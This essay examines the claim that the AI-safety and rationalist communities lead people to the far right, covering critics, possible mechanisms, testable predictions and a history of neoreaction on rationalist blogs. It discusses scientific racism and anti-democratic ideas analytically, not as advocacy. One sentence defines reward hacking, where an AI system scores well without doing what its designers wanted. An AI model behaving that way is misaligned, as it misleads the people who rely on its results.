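# The AI-safety community as an entry point to the far right: what the evidence shows

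## The claim and the communities it concerns

Some critics of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, argue that it leads some of its followers towards the far right. Most of these critics mean the rationalist community more than the field's researchers. That community formed around blogs and forums about better reasoning, and much of the field grew out of it. The argument predates 2026, but it reached a much larger audience in September of that year, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic.

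Coxon had worked on training large models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his parting post, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Ough, 2026, *Welcome to the AI doom wars*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, and dozens of members of Congress called for action.

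Commentators soon turned from the warning to the people behind it. In Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, Josh Marshall repeated a newspaper report that Coxon had spent formative years in London's rationalist circles, and called the popular versions of the movement's ideas "absurd and nonsensical". *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), presented the resignation as a planned move by a "long-time AGI doomer" backed by an organised network. In October, *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026) went further and described everyone in the field outside a rationalist core as "in effect, a smokescreen" for that core.

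Essays such as *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), by the software engineer Ian Duncan, introduced the subject of the far right into the discussion. Duncan charges that the rationalists "incubated" race science and "an affection for autocracy", and that this history matters now that the movement's alumni ask for public trust on AI. Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a partial Chinese translation with a summary, gives some of his grounds. Duncan treats Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants to abolish democracy, as one of the ways into the community, and the investor Peter Thiel gave money both to rationalist causes and to Yarvin. But Thiel has since associated AI-safety advocates with the Antichrist, so his funding of both is weak evidence that they share political views. Duncan also discusses the Zizians, a violent splinter group linked to six deaths, but accounts of the group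 describe it as vegan and anarchist, and it is not evidence of a path to the far right.

Maréchal (2026) makes a broader version of the charge in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*. What she calls "technofascism" has two main components: an "AI cult", whose ideas include rationalism, and the anti-democratic school called the Dark Enlightenment. Her leading example is Elon Musk, who is building advanced AI and called the alarm over Coxon's post a "psy op". The "cult" therefore includes people on opposite sides of the argument about AI risk, so it is hard to use as evidence about AI safety in particular.

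Others placed the same people at the other end of politics. Parker Thayer, a researcher whom Ough quotes, saw Coxon's post as the start of a publicity operation to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Thayer pointed to shared funders and to sympathetic accounts that spread the post in its first minutes. Duncan used much the same kind of evidence, a shared patron, to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Ties between people and donors are worth knowing about, but they do not show what anyone believes or how they came to believe it.

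### AI safety, the rationalists and effective altruism

The simplest definition of AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find this definition appealing but at odds with how many of the field's researchers and organisations talk. For much of its history, the term has been associated with people who worry about very capable future systems, above all about humans losing control of them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces this tradition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, both of whom treated machine intelligence as a threat to human survival. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this worry into an agenda of five engineering problems, including "reward hacking", in which a system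 scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

Yudkowsky is also the founding figure of the rationalist community. He co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, began a long series of essays on reasoning in 2006, and opened the forum LessWrong in 2009. *Rationalists* (Kleske, 2026) likens those essays to scripture and describes the community's workshops, group houses and winter ceremony about human extinction. The community's other centre is psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, which ran as Slate Star Codex from 2013 and became Astral Codex Ten in 2021. Alexander writes about medicine, culture and politics as well as AI, so he reaches people who would never read Yudkowsky's essays, and a regular reader may have no interest in AI safety.

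Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It developed in the 2000s with the help of academic philosophers, and its early followers gave mostly to causes such as malaria nets and deworming. Risks from AI later became one of its main concerns. Many people belong to both the EA and rationalist movements, though some rationalists do not consider themselves effective altruists and some effective altruists want nothing to do with the rationalists.

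The closest study of how these groups fit together is an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. They examined web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to human survival had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. A student might join a campus group, read the forums, take career advice from the same circle and end up at an AI company while still reading and discussing the forums' research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) also cites the study as evidence that members rely heavily on trust and reputation and that a relatively small group has an outsized influence on policy.

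This is good evidence that ideas and people pass easily between the three communities. But Ahmed and colleagues set out to explain how the community forms and sustains itself, not to study its members' politics. If far-right ideas did circulate on a rationalist forum, the ethnography gives a reason to think AI-safety researchers could have met them there. It does not estimate how many did, or show what they thought of those ideas.

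Shared funding also connects the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that EA "dominates the AI safety ecosystem" but makes up only a small part of global health or animal welfare work. Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in EA, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the publication discloses. The same article describes LessWrong as a de facto gathering place for many alignment researchers.

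Meanwhile, the field has grown beyond both movements. AI-safety organisations had the equivalent of about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, and those estimates leave out researchers who work on safety elsewhere. Publications show the change more clearly. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, safety papers made up 0.3% of accepted work in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, and the boundary with neighbouring topics is unclear. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a tie to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text could be retrieved, or about 16%.

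Even that 16% overstates the part that rationalists and effective altruists play, since the list of organisations includes university institutes and Google DeepMind. There are errors in the other direction too. The search missed some affiliations, and a good deal of safety work appears in reports and blog posts that no conference counts. Still, the figures are hard to square with Gyges's smokescreen, at least as a description of who does the research. Influence on policy is another matter, and there Gyges has more of a case: Yudkowsky, by Gyges's account, is advising Senator Bernie Sanders on AI. (Sanders is about as far from the far right as American senators get.)

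All this limits what the evidence can show. Most of it concerns people who read or write on rationalist sites, some of whom have nothing to do with AI safety. A university researcher who tests language models for security flaws in 2026 may never have visited LessWrong. Findings about the blogs of 2013 apply more closely to the small AI-safety field of that time than to today's.

### The currents of the far right

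"Far right" is an umbrella term for politics that reject equality between groups or reject democracy. The alt-right is the mostly online white-nationalist movement that became prominent around 2015. The alt-lite is close to the alt-right, and its figures reject establishment conservatism but do not openly endorse white nationalism.

Neoreaction is the anti-democratic, anti-egalitarian school of thought that Yarvin and the philosopher Nick Land began. It is also called the Dark Enlightenment, after a long essay that Land published online in 2012. Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, a profile of Land, describes neoreaction as existing mainly on blogs and calls it "a crossroads for the emerging strains of the online far right". Scientific racism is the claim, presented as science, that races differ by nature in intelligence or worth. Its proponents often call it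 "human biodiversity".

These currents overlap, but a person can accept one without the others. Someone may believe the claims of scientific racism and still vote for a liberal party. According to Duncan, Yarvin takes white nationalists seriously but disagrees with them because they still believe that the people should rule. A survey that counts neoreactionaries will therefore miss most of the alt-right, and a study of alt-right commenters on YouTube may provide little evidence about who believes what about race and intelligence.

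### Four claims inside one charge

Critics often call the AI-safety community a "pipeline" to the far right. Kleske instead uses the word for the route from rationalist workshops into AI-safety jobs. In the critics' sense, "pipeline" can stand for at least four claims, which need very different amounts of proof.

The most modest version of the claim is that these spaces host far-right ideas. Dated posts, comment threads, moderation decisions and conference programmes can all support it, and critics cite the guest list of Manifest, a forecasting conference, as one example. Transformer mentions that LessWrong carries posts on "techno-eugenics" beside its alignment research. One has to read the posts to tell whether they promote far-right ideas, because a forum also displays an idea when its members criticise it. Many rationalists defend open debate about vile views because they would rather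 refute them than let them gain the appeal of forbidden knowledge. Some critics think hosting such ideas is bad enough in itself, even if no reader moves towards the far right as a result.

A further claim is that the spaces share an audience with the far right. Evidence for this would be the same accounts active in both places, or readers who name both in a survey. Hosting far-right posts does not show a shared audience, since the posts may go unread or meet only hostile readers. Audiences can also overlap without any hosting, because far-right readers might come to a blog for its essays on statistics. The size of an overlap depends on which group it is measured against. Suppose a rationalist forum has 10,000 users, a far-right board has 500, and 100 people use both. The shared users are then 1% of the forum and 20% of the board, so a critic and a defender could cite very different figures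 and both be accurate.

The claim that people move from one to the other is stronger still. An overlap at a single moment does not show which came first, since the 100 shared users might have started on the far-right board and found the forum afterwards. It can also miss movement altogether, because somebody who leaves the forum before joining the board never appears in both at once. Showing movement requires dates, or people's own accounts of where they began. The rationalists have such evidence about their own recruitment. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong, a quarter of users had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction by Yudkowsky.

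Even if 60 of the 100 shared users posted on the rationalist forum before the far-right board, that may only mean that the forum is older, or so large that most people with their interests pass through it. A fair test compares the rationalist forum's users with similar people who started elsewhere, such as on a programming forum, to see whether the rationalist users reach the far-right board more often.

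The strongest claim is that the first community causes the move, meaning that some people join the far right who would not have joined had they never encountered that community. A higher rate of movement does not establish this, because it could reflect a selection effect. Young men who like long arguments and distrust mainstream opinion may enjoy both a rationalist blog and a neoreactionary one, and would have found the second without the first. To separate the two explanations, a study has to compare people who were alike beforehand and differed only in their exposure to the first community. The best evidence would come from random exposure, such as when a site changes its recommendations for a random half of its users. The sudden closure of a forum could also help if a similar forum stayed open for comparison.

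Reading a forum might convince a few people that democracy has failed and lead others to give up that idea, and those others would leave no trace on any far-right board. In the example, the dates of the 60 people's posts would look the same whether the forum caused all of their moves or none of them.

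## Why a path to the far right might exist, and why it might not

Dates alone cannot show whether a forum changed anyone's politics, so it matters a lot whether there is a plausible way it could have. Critics have proposed several mechanisms, most of them about rationalist blogs and forums. Only the argument that traces these movements back to eugenics is mainly about the people who build advanced AI. None of these critics counts how many readers moved to the far right, but each account has implications that surveys, experiments or posting records could test.

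### Open debate

In a 2020 New Yorker article about Slate Star Codex, the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus wrote that rationalists had given "safe harbor to some genuinely egregious ideas", among them scientific racism and neoreaction. He described their willingness to discuss such ideas calmly, often with "monstrous people", as a point of pride and part of the community's identity. If a forum judges comments by their manners and reasoning and ignores their conclusions, a polite neoreactionary would get a hearing there that most sites would refuse. Readers would meet his ideas in their most careful form and see people they respect treating them as worth an answer. A few would find the ideas convincing and look for more.

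The rationalists' usual defence, that open argument refutes bad ideas, works only if someone competent writes the rebuttal and the people who read the idea also read the rebuttal. Even an opponent's summary can win an idea some sympathy. One LessWrong commenter, who had never heard of neoreaction before reading Alexander's account of it, found its criticism of progressive politics interesting and even persuasive, but could not understand the leap from there to the divine right of kings. People who describe a pipeline to the far right tend to overlook readers like this one, who accept part of the case and go no further.

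Rationalists treat some ideas as "information hazards" that people should keep to themselves, so they do not debate everything in the open. The best known is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it. Critics can fairly say that the community was willing to suppress this thought experiment, so it could have suppressed race science too and chose not to.

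If open debate recruits people to the far right, readers who follow threads about far-right ideas should become more sympathetic to those ideas than similar readers who skip the threads. They should become less sympathetic if the rebuttals work.

### Forums that ban less than others

Alexander himself described how a tolerant forum can fill up with extremists. In *Neutral vs Conservative* (2017), he concluded that anyone who founds a refuge from witch-hunts will end up with "approximately three principled civil libertarians and seven zillion witches". His example was Voat, a copy of Reddit that promised to welcome everyone, set up by users angry that Reddit had banned some people and restricted offensive topics. Voat attracted a small share of ordinary Reddit users, who were curious or believed in free speech, and, by Alexander's rough estimate, nearly all the people Reddit had wanted to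 be rid of. Its membership was therefore very different from Reddit's, even though its rules were close to Reddit's old ones.

Alexander wrote this as a liberal, about conservative media and breakaway websites, and did not apply it to his own blog. Critics have to add the step that a blog known for tolerating what other sites delete should attract the people who wrote it. Comments under the essay show that some readers were well to his right. One defended Breitbart's coverage of race and hate crimes. Another called leftism "obviously wrong" and supposed that only emotional revulsion kept Alexander from joining the right. Others argued back, and Alexander told the Breitbart defender that anyone who picks the issues where the right is correct will find Breitbart more accurate.

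The comparison with Voat is limited because Voat had little to offer except its permissiveness, whereas Slate Star Codex also had psychiatry, statistics and AI, and its far-right visitors joined a large readership that had come for other reasons. Sheon Han argues in *Rat Traps* (2024), an essay on the rationalist blogs, that any community with open membership risks being represented by its worst followers. A community could get a far-right reputation this way even if none of its regular readers changed their views.

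In Alexander's account, moreover, the "witches" already held their views when they arrived. Lenient moderation would therefore lead the forum to host far-right users and share an audience with far-right sites, but people would be moving from the far right into the forum, which is the reverse of a pipeline. The forum would become a pipeline only if the newcomers persuaded the regulars, or drove out enough liberals to change what the remaining readers think is normal. If the forum is mainly a refuge, posting dates should show that most users active in both places appeared on far-right boards first and joined the forum in bursts, soon after other sites banned them.

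### Intelligence, enhancement and a reasonable tone

Another argument starts from the subjects rationalists like to discuss. They are interested in intelligence both because AI may surpass human intelligence and because people might enhance it. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, the philosopher Émile Torres finds the same preoccupation among longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. One of Torres's examples is a 2014 paper in which Bostrom discusses selecting embryos over ten rounds to gain up to 130 IQ points.

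Readers who become curious about the inheritance of intelligence will eventually come across claims about race, and find that most universities and newspapers treat those claims as unacceptable. This taboo can have innocent explanations, including that scholars examined the claims and found them unsound. But to someone who takes pride in following evidence against social pressure, the taboo can look like a sign that the claims are true. Scientific racism also flatters such readers by letting them see themselves as brave for looking into it.

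Torres describes one case that resembles part of this. Olle Häggström, a Swedish scholar who works on threats to human survival, wrote that people who had thought of Charles Murray as a racist for decades owed it to him to hear his interview with the podcaster Sam Harris. They would discover "what a wise and sane person he really is", in Torres's translation. Murray co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book well known for its claims about race and IQ. Häggström's remark shows a sympathetic host improving a guest's reputation. It does not show that Häggström adopted Murray's views on race or moved to the far right, and the influence it describes came from a popular podcast rather than the AI-safety community.

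An essayist in the Christian magazine Mere Orthodoxy, a declared opponent of Nick Land, raises a more philosophical version of the worry, arguing that the view of human beings common among rationalists "utterly undermines human sacredness". If people's worth depends on their abilities, a claim that groups differ in ability becomes a claim about worth. But many secular people believe in equal rights without believing that anything is sacred. Despite criticizing rationalists' views, the essayist called the New York Times article about Alexander a "hit piece".

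Elizabeth Sandifer, who wrote a book on neoreaction, puts more weight on the way Alexander writes. A hostile blog post, *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024), quotes her case at length. She argues that LessWrong consists mostly of hobbyists who reinvent academic subjects and refuse to admit their errors. In her view, some of them took up pseudoscience about race, and white supremacists exploit the community's tolerance of it. She says Alexander comes across as someone innocently asking questions, and she calls his readers "extremely fertile grounds for white nationalist recruitment". She describes his prose as "beige" and argues that his long, mild posts make readers feel they are thinking hard while making the weak arguments difficult to find.

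Han is far friendlier to the rationalists but agrees that style affects belief, and describes their usual style as sober, "laboriously balanced" and full of numbers. Style plausibly does affect belief, but that doesn't mean this style favours the far right. The post that quotes Sandifer also quotes Alexandros Marinos, who complains that Alexander's essay on ivermectin persuaded people despite dozens of factual errors. That essay argued against using the drug for Covid, as mainstream medicine did, so even if Marinos is right about the errors, the style led those readers towards the conventional view.

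Researchers could test Sandifer's argument fairly easily by giving randomly chosen readers the same claim about race and intelligence in patient or crude prose, with or without a rebuttal, and comparing how many accept it. Testing the argument about subject matter would take a longer study. If that argument is right, belief in innate racial differences should rise after people join a rationalist forum, and rise faster than among people of similar age and education who are also interested in genetics but read about it elsewhere.

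### Exposure by degrees

People may move to the far right by gradually getting used to it, without being argued into it. Luke Munn describes this process among people drawn to the alt-right in *The Alt-Right Pipeline* (2019). He drew on video testimonies, YouTube comments, chat logs and earlier studies, and proposed three phases that can overlap or repeat.

Normalisation relies on jokes and memes. A slur shocks readers at first, but they come to expect it after seeing it a few times. Irony helps, because anyone who objects can be told it was a joke. During acclimation, people get comfortable in one online space, take its tone as normal and move on to a harsher one. Commentators they once found daring start to seem timid. By the dehumanisation stage, people see opponents and minorities as a faceless mass. Some in the alt-right call other people "NPCs", after video game characters who only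 follow a script.

One of Munn's examples is a lonely, depressed man who began with self-help videos on YouTube. The site recommended the podcaster Stefan Molyneux, whose show led the man to conservative commentators and eventually to Jared Taylor, a white supremacist. The man came to see Molyneux as an authority and trusted his guests as well, because he assumed Molyneux had vetted them.

Munn's account doesn't mention rationalist or AI-safety forums, and parts of it fit them poorly. He says that users acclimate through habit rather than reasoned agreement, because they face more content than they could ever assess. A long essay with a critical comment section requires almost the opposite kind of attention, and no algorithm plays a more extreme essay when it ends. The part about borrowed trust applies more easily, because a blogger who courteously debates a neoreactionary may make him seem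 worth reading, even if the blogger concludes that he is wrong.

Munn's accounts also come from people who had a conversion to describe, which leaves out those who watched the same videos and got bored. Munn does not claim that the media determine the outcome, and in the opening of his later book *Red Pilled* (2023) he writes that part of their power lies in amplifying desires a person already has. A selection effect could therefore account for some of the journeys.

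If rationalist forums are an early stage in such a process, individual records should show people making many small moves from milder to harsher spaces over months or years, with their language growing harsher too. A sudden jump from a rationalist forum to a neo-Nazi board, or a long stay on the forum with no change in tone, would fit Munn's account poorly.

### The argument from descent

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres made the best-known historical argument in a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are movements that hope to remake humanity through technology, settle space or create superhuman intelligence.

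DAIR, Gebru's institute, argues on its page about the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes from a set of values that grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. As a result, it argues, attitudes such as racism, classism and ableism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, which then produces systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power while its members talk of "safety".

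Transhumanism has a historical link to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading figure in the British Eugenics Society. Transhumanists and their critics disagree about how much of eugenics survived in the movement. According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), *The TESCREAL Bundle* distinguishes a first wave of eugenics, which tried to control who had children, from a second wave, which looks to genetic engineering and similar technology. Transhumanists say they broke with the first wave. An official FAQ of the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom mostly wrote, condemns the old coercion and rejects its "racialist and classist assumptions". Gebru and Torres doubt that the break was complete.

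In a Truthdig article, Torres tries to show continuity in recent work. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, among the dangers to humanity. Two other philosophers in the same circles, Anders Sandberg and Julian Savulescu, drew on *The Bell Curve* in a book chapter about IQ and social problems. This evidence is stronger than evidence of intellectual ancestry because it concerns what living writers cite and believe.

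In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. The bundle includes both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delaying it causes deaths. Brennan accepts that they share assumptions, much as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. This is a good objection to the idea of a single ideology, but it does not address the eugenic history. Globaia, in its digest of the paper, concedes that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies.

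An idea's origins are, by themselves, very weak evidence of what its present readers will come to believe. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also developed statistical correlation, yet learning to calculate a correlation has no evident tendency to turn students into eugenicists. The past matters if something still brings the old belief to new readers, such as a shared premise, a reading list or a respected teacher. Torres's citations could do this, since someone who follows a footnote about intelligence may arrive at Murray. The history doesn't show how many readers follow it or what they make of Murray.

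According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), some AI-ethics researchers argue that these ideologies undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research. Critics mostly use the argument for this purpose, rather than to show that the field leads people to the far right. Whether a field's origins are shameful doesn't settle whether it leads people there.

The newest work in this line, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), is about AI safety itself and builds on Gebru and Torres to explain why the field pays so little attention to racism. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none made it central. This is partly because each paper received only one main label and work on discrimination counted as ethics, but 8 is still a very small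 number. The result also helps the field's defenders, since someone who read only these papers would encounter almost no claims about race, racist or otherwise. If there is a path from AI safety to scientific racism, it probably runs through the blogs, forums and social events around the research.

The community's origins could create a pipeline to the far right only if newcomers absorbed the attitudes it inherited. If they did, long-standing members should hold those attitudes more strongly than when they joined, and the increase should be larger than any among comparable people outside the community.

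### Reasons to expect the opposite

The same communities could also lead people away from the far right. Someone already curious about neoreaction may find, for the first time, opponents who know the argument and answer it. Munn quotes a woman who recalled that what she heard on anti-feminist channels had "all seemed like the common sense logic they said it was". Such claims are harder to believe when other members keep objecting. If rebuttal works, people who were active on far-right boards before joining a rationalist forum should post less on those boards afterwards, compared with similar users who never joined.

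Rationalists also have a habit of refusing to follow an argument all the way, which Brennan describes as "getting off the crazy train." People accept several strange premises but stop when they see that the argument leads to an appalling conclusion, even if they cannot say exactly which premise was wrong. This safeguard is not very principled, but it may be useful for a community that enjoys provocative arguments.

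Most respondents to reader surveys describe themselves as liberal or social democratic, so a newcomer with far-right views will meet more opponents than allies. People who live in the community's group houses or hope to work in its organisations could lose friends and a career if they became white nationalists. But a liberal majority is weak evidence against a pipeline, since the people a pipeline moves to the far right start out somewhere else. A small share of a large readership can also be a lot of people. It would be more useful to know whether individual members, including those who later leave, move right over the years.

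Effective altruism adds a moral barrier. Its followers try to give equal weight to everyone's interests, and many donate to strangers on other continents. The usual case for AI safety is likewise about everyone's survival. These commitments are hard to combine with white nationalism. They are easier to combine with neoreaction, because a person could want all of humanity to flourish and believe that an unelected ruler would manage it best. The barrier should therefore be lower for anti-democratic ideas than for racist ones, and committed effective altruists should differ from casual readers more on race than on democracy.

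Silva and Oduro doubt that "humanity" means everyone in practice. Following the theorist Sylvia Wynter, they argue that the white middle-class man has long stood in for the whole species, so that harm to Black people counts as "bias" and never as catastrophe. This may explain much of the neglect of racism, but the pipeline claim is about people joining a movement that promotes racism, which those who neglect it do not necessarily do.

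Torres, by contrast, identified as a longtermist until about 2019 and then became one of the movement's fiercest critics. One case can't show how common such exits are, but a study that looked only for departures to the right would miss them. Several of these mechanisms may also affect different readers of the same blog at once, so researchers need to count movement in both directions.

| Mechanism | What the data should show if it works | What would count against it |
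|---|---|---|
| Open debate spreads far-right ideas | Readers of such threads warm to the ideas more than similar readers who skip them | Their views cool or stay the same |
| Lenient moderation attracts extremists | Shared users start on far-right boards and arrive after bans elsewhere | Most shared users start on the rationalist forum |
| Interest in intelligence leads to scientific racism | Belief in innate racial differences rises after joining, faster than among similar outsiders | The belief was there before they joined |
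| A patient style makes racism respectable | The same claim wins more agreement in mild prose | Tone makes no difference |
| Exposure works by degrees | People move through harsher spaces in small steps | Sudden jumps, or long membership without change |
| Inherited eugenic attitudes pass to newcomers | Members absorb the attitudes over time | Members change no more than similar outsiders |
| Rebuttal draws people back | Far-right users post less on far-right boards after joining | Their activity continues or grows |
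| Liberal membership discourages drift | Members stay put or move left over the years | Members move right, or leave for the far right |
| Concern for all humanity protects against racism | Committed effective altruists reject ethnic nationalism more than casual readers do | Commitment makes no difference |

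## Case history: neoreaction and the rationalist blogs

Neoreaction has better-documented ties to the rationalists than any other far-right movement, because its founder argued with them in public and almost everyone involved wrote at great length. Most of the people in this history are bloggers and their readers. Of those said to have moved to the far right, only Michael Anissimov worked for an AI-safety organisation.

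### Yarvin and Overcoming Bias

Curtis Yarvin, a programmer, started the blog Unqualified Reservations in 2007 under the pen name Mencius Moldbug. He had first commented on 2Blowhards, a right-wing blog that published his first manifesto as a guest post, according to *Neoreactionary movement*, an article on the left-leaning site RationalWiki. He also commented on Overcoming Bias, where the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote before Yudkowsky started LessWrong.

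Yarvin's main dispute with Hanson was about futarchy, Hanson's plan to let voters choose a country's goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. Yarvin attacked the plan in a 7,400-word post. In *Reply to Moldbug*, Hanson called the attack "confused and rambling", credited Yarvin with "passion and potential", and told most readers to skip the reply because it would be tedious.

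The two debated in person in January 2010. Yarvin, writing as Moldbug, recalled it as his first public appearance since a television quiz for high schools in the 1980s (*The Hanson-Moldbug debate*, 2010). His chief complaint, which Hanson quoted on his own blog in *My Moldbug Debate*, was that rich people could rig the markets. Suppose a market picks White's opening move in a chess game, and somebody has a side bet that pays $X if White plays a certain move. That person can buy enough shares in the move to make the market choose it, and will profit if the purchase loses them less than $X. By Yarvin's account, Hanson's answers included experiments with undergraduates and a theoretical model in which the manipulator's losses have no limit.

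The argument matters here because of who took part. Hanson's readers saw a writer they respected share a stage with a man who wanted to abolish democracy, and some must have gone on to read that man's blog. Nobody recorded how many did or what they made of it.

Yarvin himself did not become a reactionary through the rationalists. He came from a liberal family and was a libertarian in the 1990s, when he read the economists Ludwig von Mises and Murray Rothbard. He has dated his break with mainstream opinion to the 2004 election, when he believed the attacks on John Kerry's war record and was astonished that Kerry did not drop out. In Raskin's *Interview with Curtis Yarvin*, he still says he loves the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, "to death". His politics were already formed when he arrived at Overcoming Bias, where he was looking for converts.

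He seems to have found few. LessWrong users later discussed a post asking why Moldbug was so popular on the site, and one of them summed up the replies as "He's not."

### Anissimov and More Right

Anissimov is the critics' strongest example because he spoke for the field's founding institution. He was media director of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and helped organise its Singularity Summit from 2009 to 2012, according to *Michael Anissimov*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, an AI-safety research site. He later wrote a guide to neoreaction that criticised democracy.

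Anissimov gave his own account in an interview with the pseudonymous writer tracingwoodgrains, who is openly a friend of many rationalists. He began volunteering for the institute in about 2002, at nineteen, before he had settled political views. He started reading Yarvin in 2008 or 2009 but kept quiet about it at work, partly because he feared that politics would distract from the institute's goals and partly because he did not want to alienate his friends, whom he remembered as typical Berkeley liberals who went to Burning Man. He wrote openly about his politics only after the institute let him go in 2012. He hoped to persuade other rationalists but found them uninterested, and he says he became an outcast and had to make new friends.

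Anissimov moved to the far right while working in AI safety, but it is much less clear whether the job had anything to do with it. He could plausibly have found Yarvin through a link from Overcoming Bias, where Yarvin was commenting at about that time, but the interview does not establish this. As a young man in the Bay Area with an interest in futurism, he could have come across a programmer's blog about politics in other ways. His colleagues' opinions apparently weighed against the move. The account is also his own, given years afterwards, and he blames nobody else in it.

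Silence like his makes such moves hard to date from public posts. A researcher who relied only on the dates of what Anissimov published would place his turn to neoreaction after he left the institute, which is three or four years too late.

Anissimov wrote for the group blog More Right, whose name plays on LessWrong. tracingwoodgrains places its founding after the rationalists had publicly rebutted Anissimov. The blog's introduction, reproduced in the LessWrong post *More Right launched*, traces it to letters that "like minded people" exchanged in late 2012, so at least the group was older than Scott Alexander's 2013 rebuttal. According to the introduction, the founders began by studying what cognitive science has found about errors in human reasoning, which is LessWrong's central subject, and ended up reading "serious 19th century gentlemen denouncing democracy". Along the way they came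 across findings that drew disapproving stares from other people, which "only whetted our appetites".

Of all the documents in this history, the introduction comes closest to describing a pipeline. Its authors say that rationalist reading was their first step and that the taboo on certain findings drew them further, much as critics suspect. But it is a manifesto, and they had good reason to present their politics as the result of clear thinking. They do not mention what they believed before they took up cognitive science, so their account is also consistent with their having already been conservatives.

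LessWrong users reacted with both relief and irritation. One user hoped the new blog would draw "race realism" and pickup artistry away from the site, and another agreed despite being interested in some of those discussions. Their comments confirm that LessWrong had been hosting such talk and that some regulars wanted it gone.

Other users complained that More Right had closed its comments, except for a monthly open thread, and asked critics to email instead. A left-wing Russian user had wanted to answer a passing remark that presented Vladimir Putin as a successful authoritarian. He had a list of objections, from corruption to the barely functioning public services he lived with, but thought it too slight to email. He would have posted it on LessWrong. If open rebuttal protects readers from far-right ideas, anyone who followed the founders to their new blog lost much of that protection.

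### The press reports of 2013

In November 2013 the technology site TechCrunch ran an article called "Geeks for Monarchy", which introduced many people to neoreaction. Its only sentence about LessWrong reported that neoreactionaries sometimes turned up there and on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, "having cryptic conversations about 'Moldbug' and 'the Cathedral'". The Cathedral is Yarvin's name for the universities and the press, which he believes jointly govern public opinion. tracingwoodgrains, who disputes most later accounts of the link between LessWrong and neoreaction, considers TechCrunch's sentence fair.

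Yarvin responded to the article with scorn for the rationalists, calling them humourless and comparing LessWrong to Robespierre's Cult of Reason and Lenin's museums of atheism. He wrote that reason is wisdom and that "there is no way of becoming reasonable, other than to be reasonable". LessWrong users copied his remarks into *Open Thread, November 23-30, 2013* (2013). One pointed out that the rationalists' main recruiting tool was a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. Another thought Yarvin was "somewhat on target", because LessWrong had never found a way to measure whether it made anyone wiser. That user agreed with his criticism of the site but was not adopting his politics. Yarvin had sympathetic readers on LessWrong, but he was hardly trying to win them over as allies.

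According to tracingwoodgrains, Yudkowsky denounced neoreactionaries soon after Anissimov went public, and believed that people should block them, delete their comments and refuse to argue with them. LessWrong, the site he founded, did not follow that approach. A year later it hosted a thread of more than 600 comments in which neoreactionaries were invited to explain their views. His disavowal is good evidence of his own opinion but much weaker evidence of what readers would have found on the site.

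### Alexander's essays and the people who answered

In 2013 Scott Alexander published two very long essays on reactionary thought. The first summarized it sympathetically, and the second, an "Anti-Reactionary FAQ" of about 30,000 words, tried to refute it.

Alexander meant his summary to put the reactionary case as well as its believers would, and some of it is startling. In one passage he presented the argument that societies should treat prisoners either very kindly or very strictly, because both approaches are humane and effective while anything in between is cruel and useless. The strict option was corporal punishment. He added that some reactionaries applied the same reasoning to war, and asked what would have happened if America had dropped a nuclear bomb on Hanoi.

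In the FAQ, Alexander argued mainly against Anissimov and disputed nearly all of his claims about social decline. For instance, Alexander pointed out that the murder rate had stayed fairly steady, which suggested that better reporting accounted for most of the much larger rise in recorded crime.

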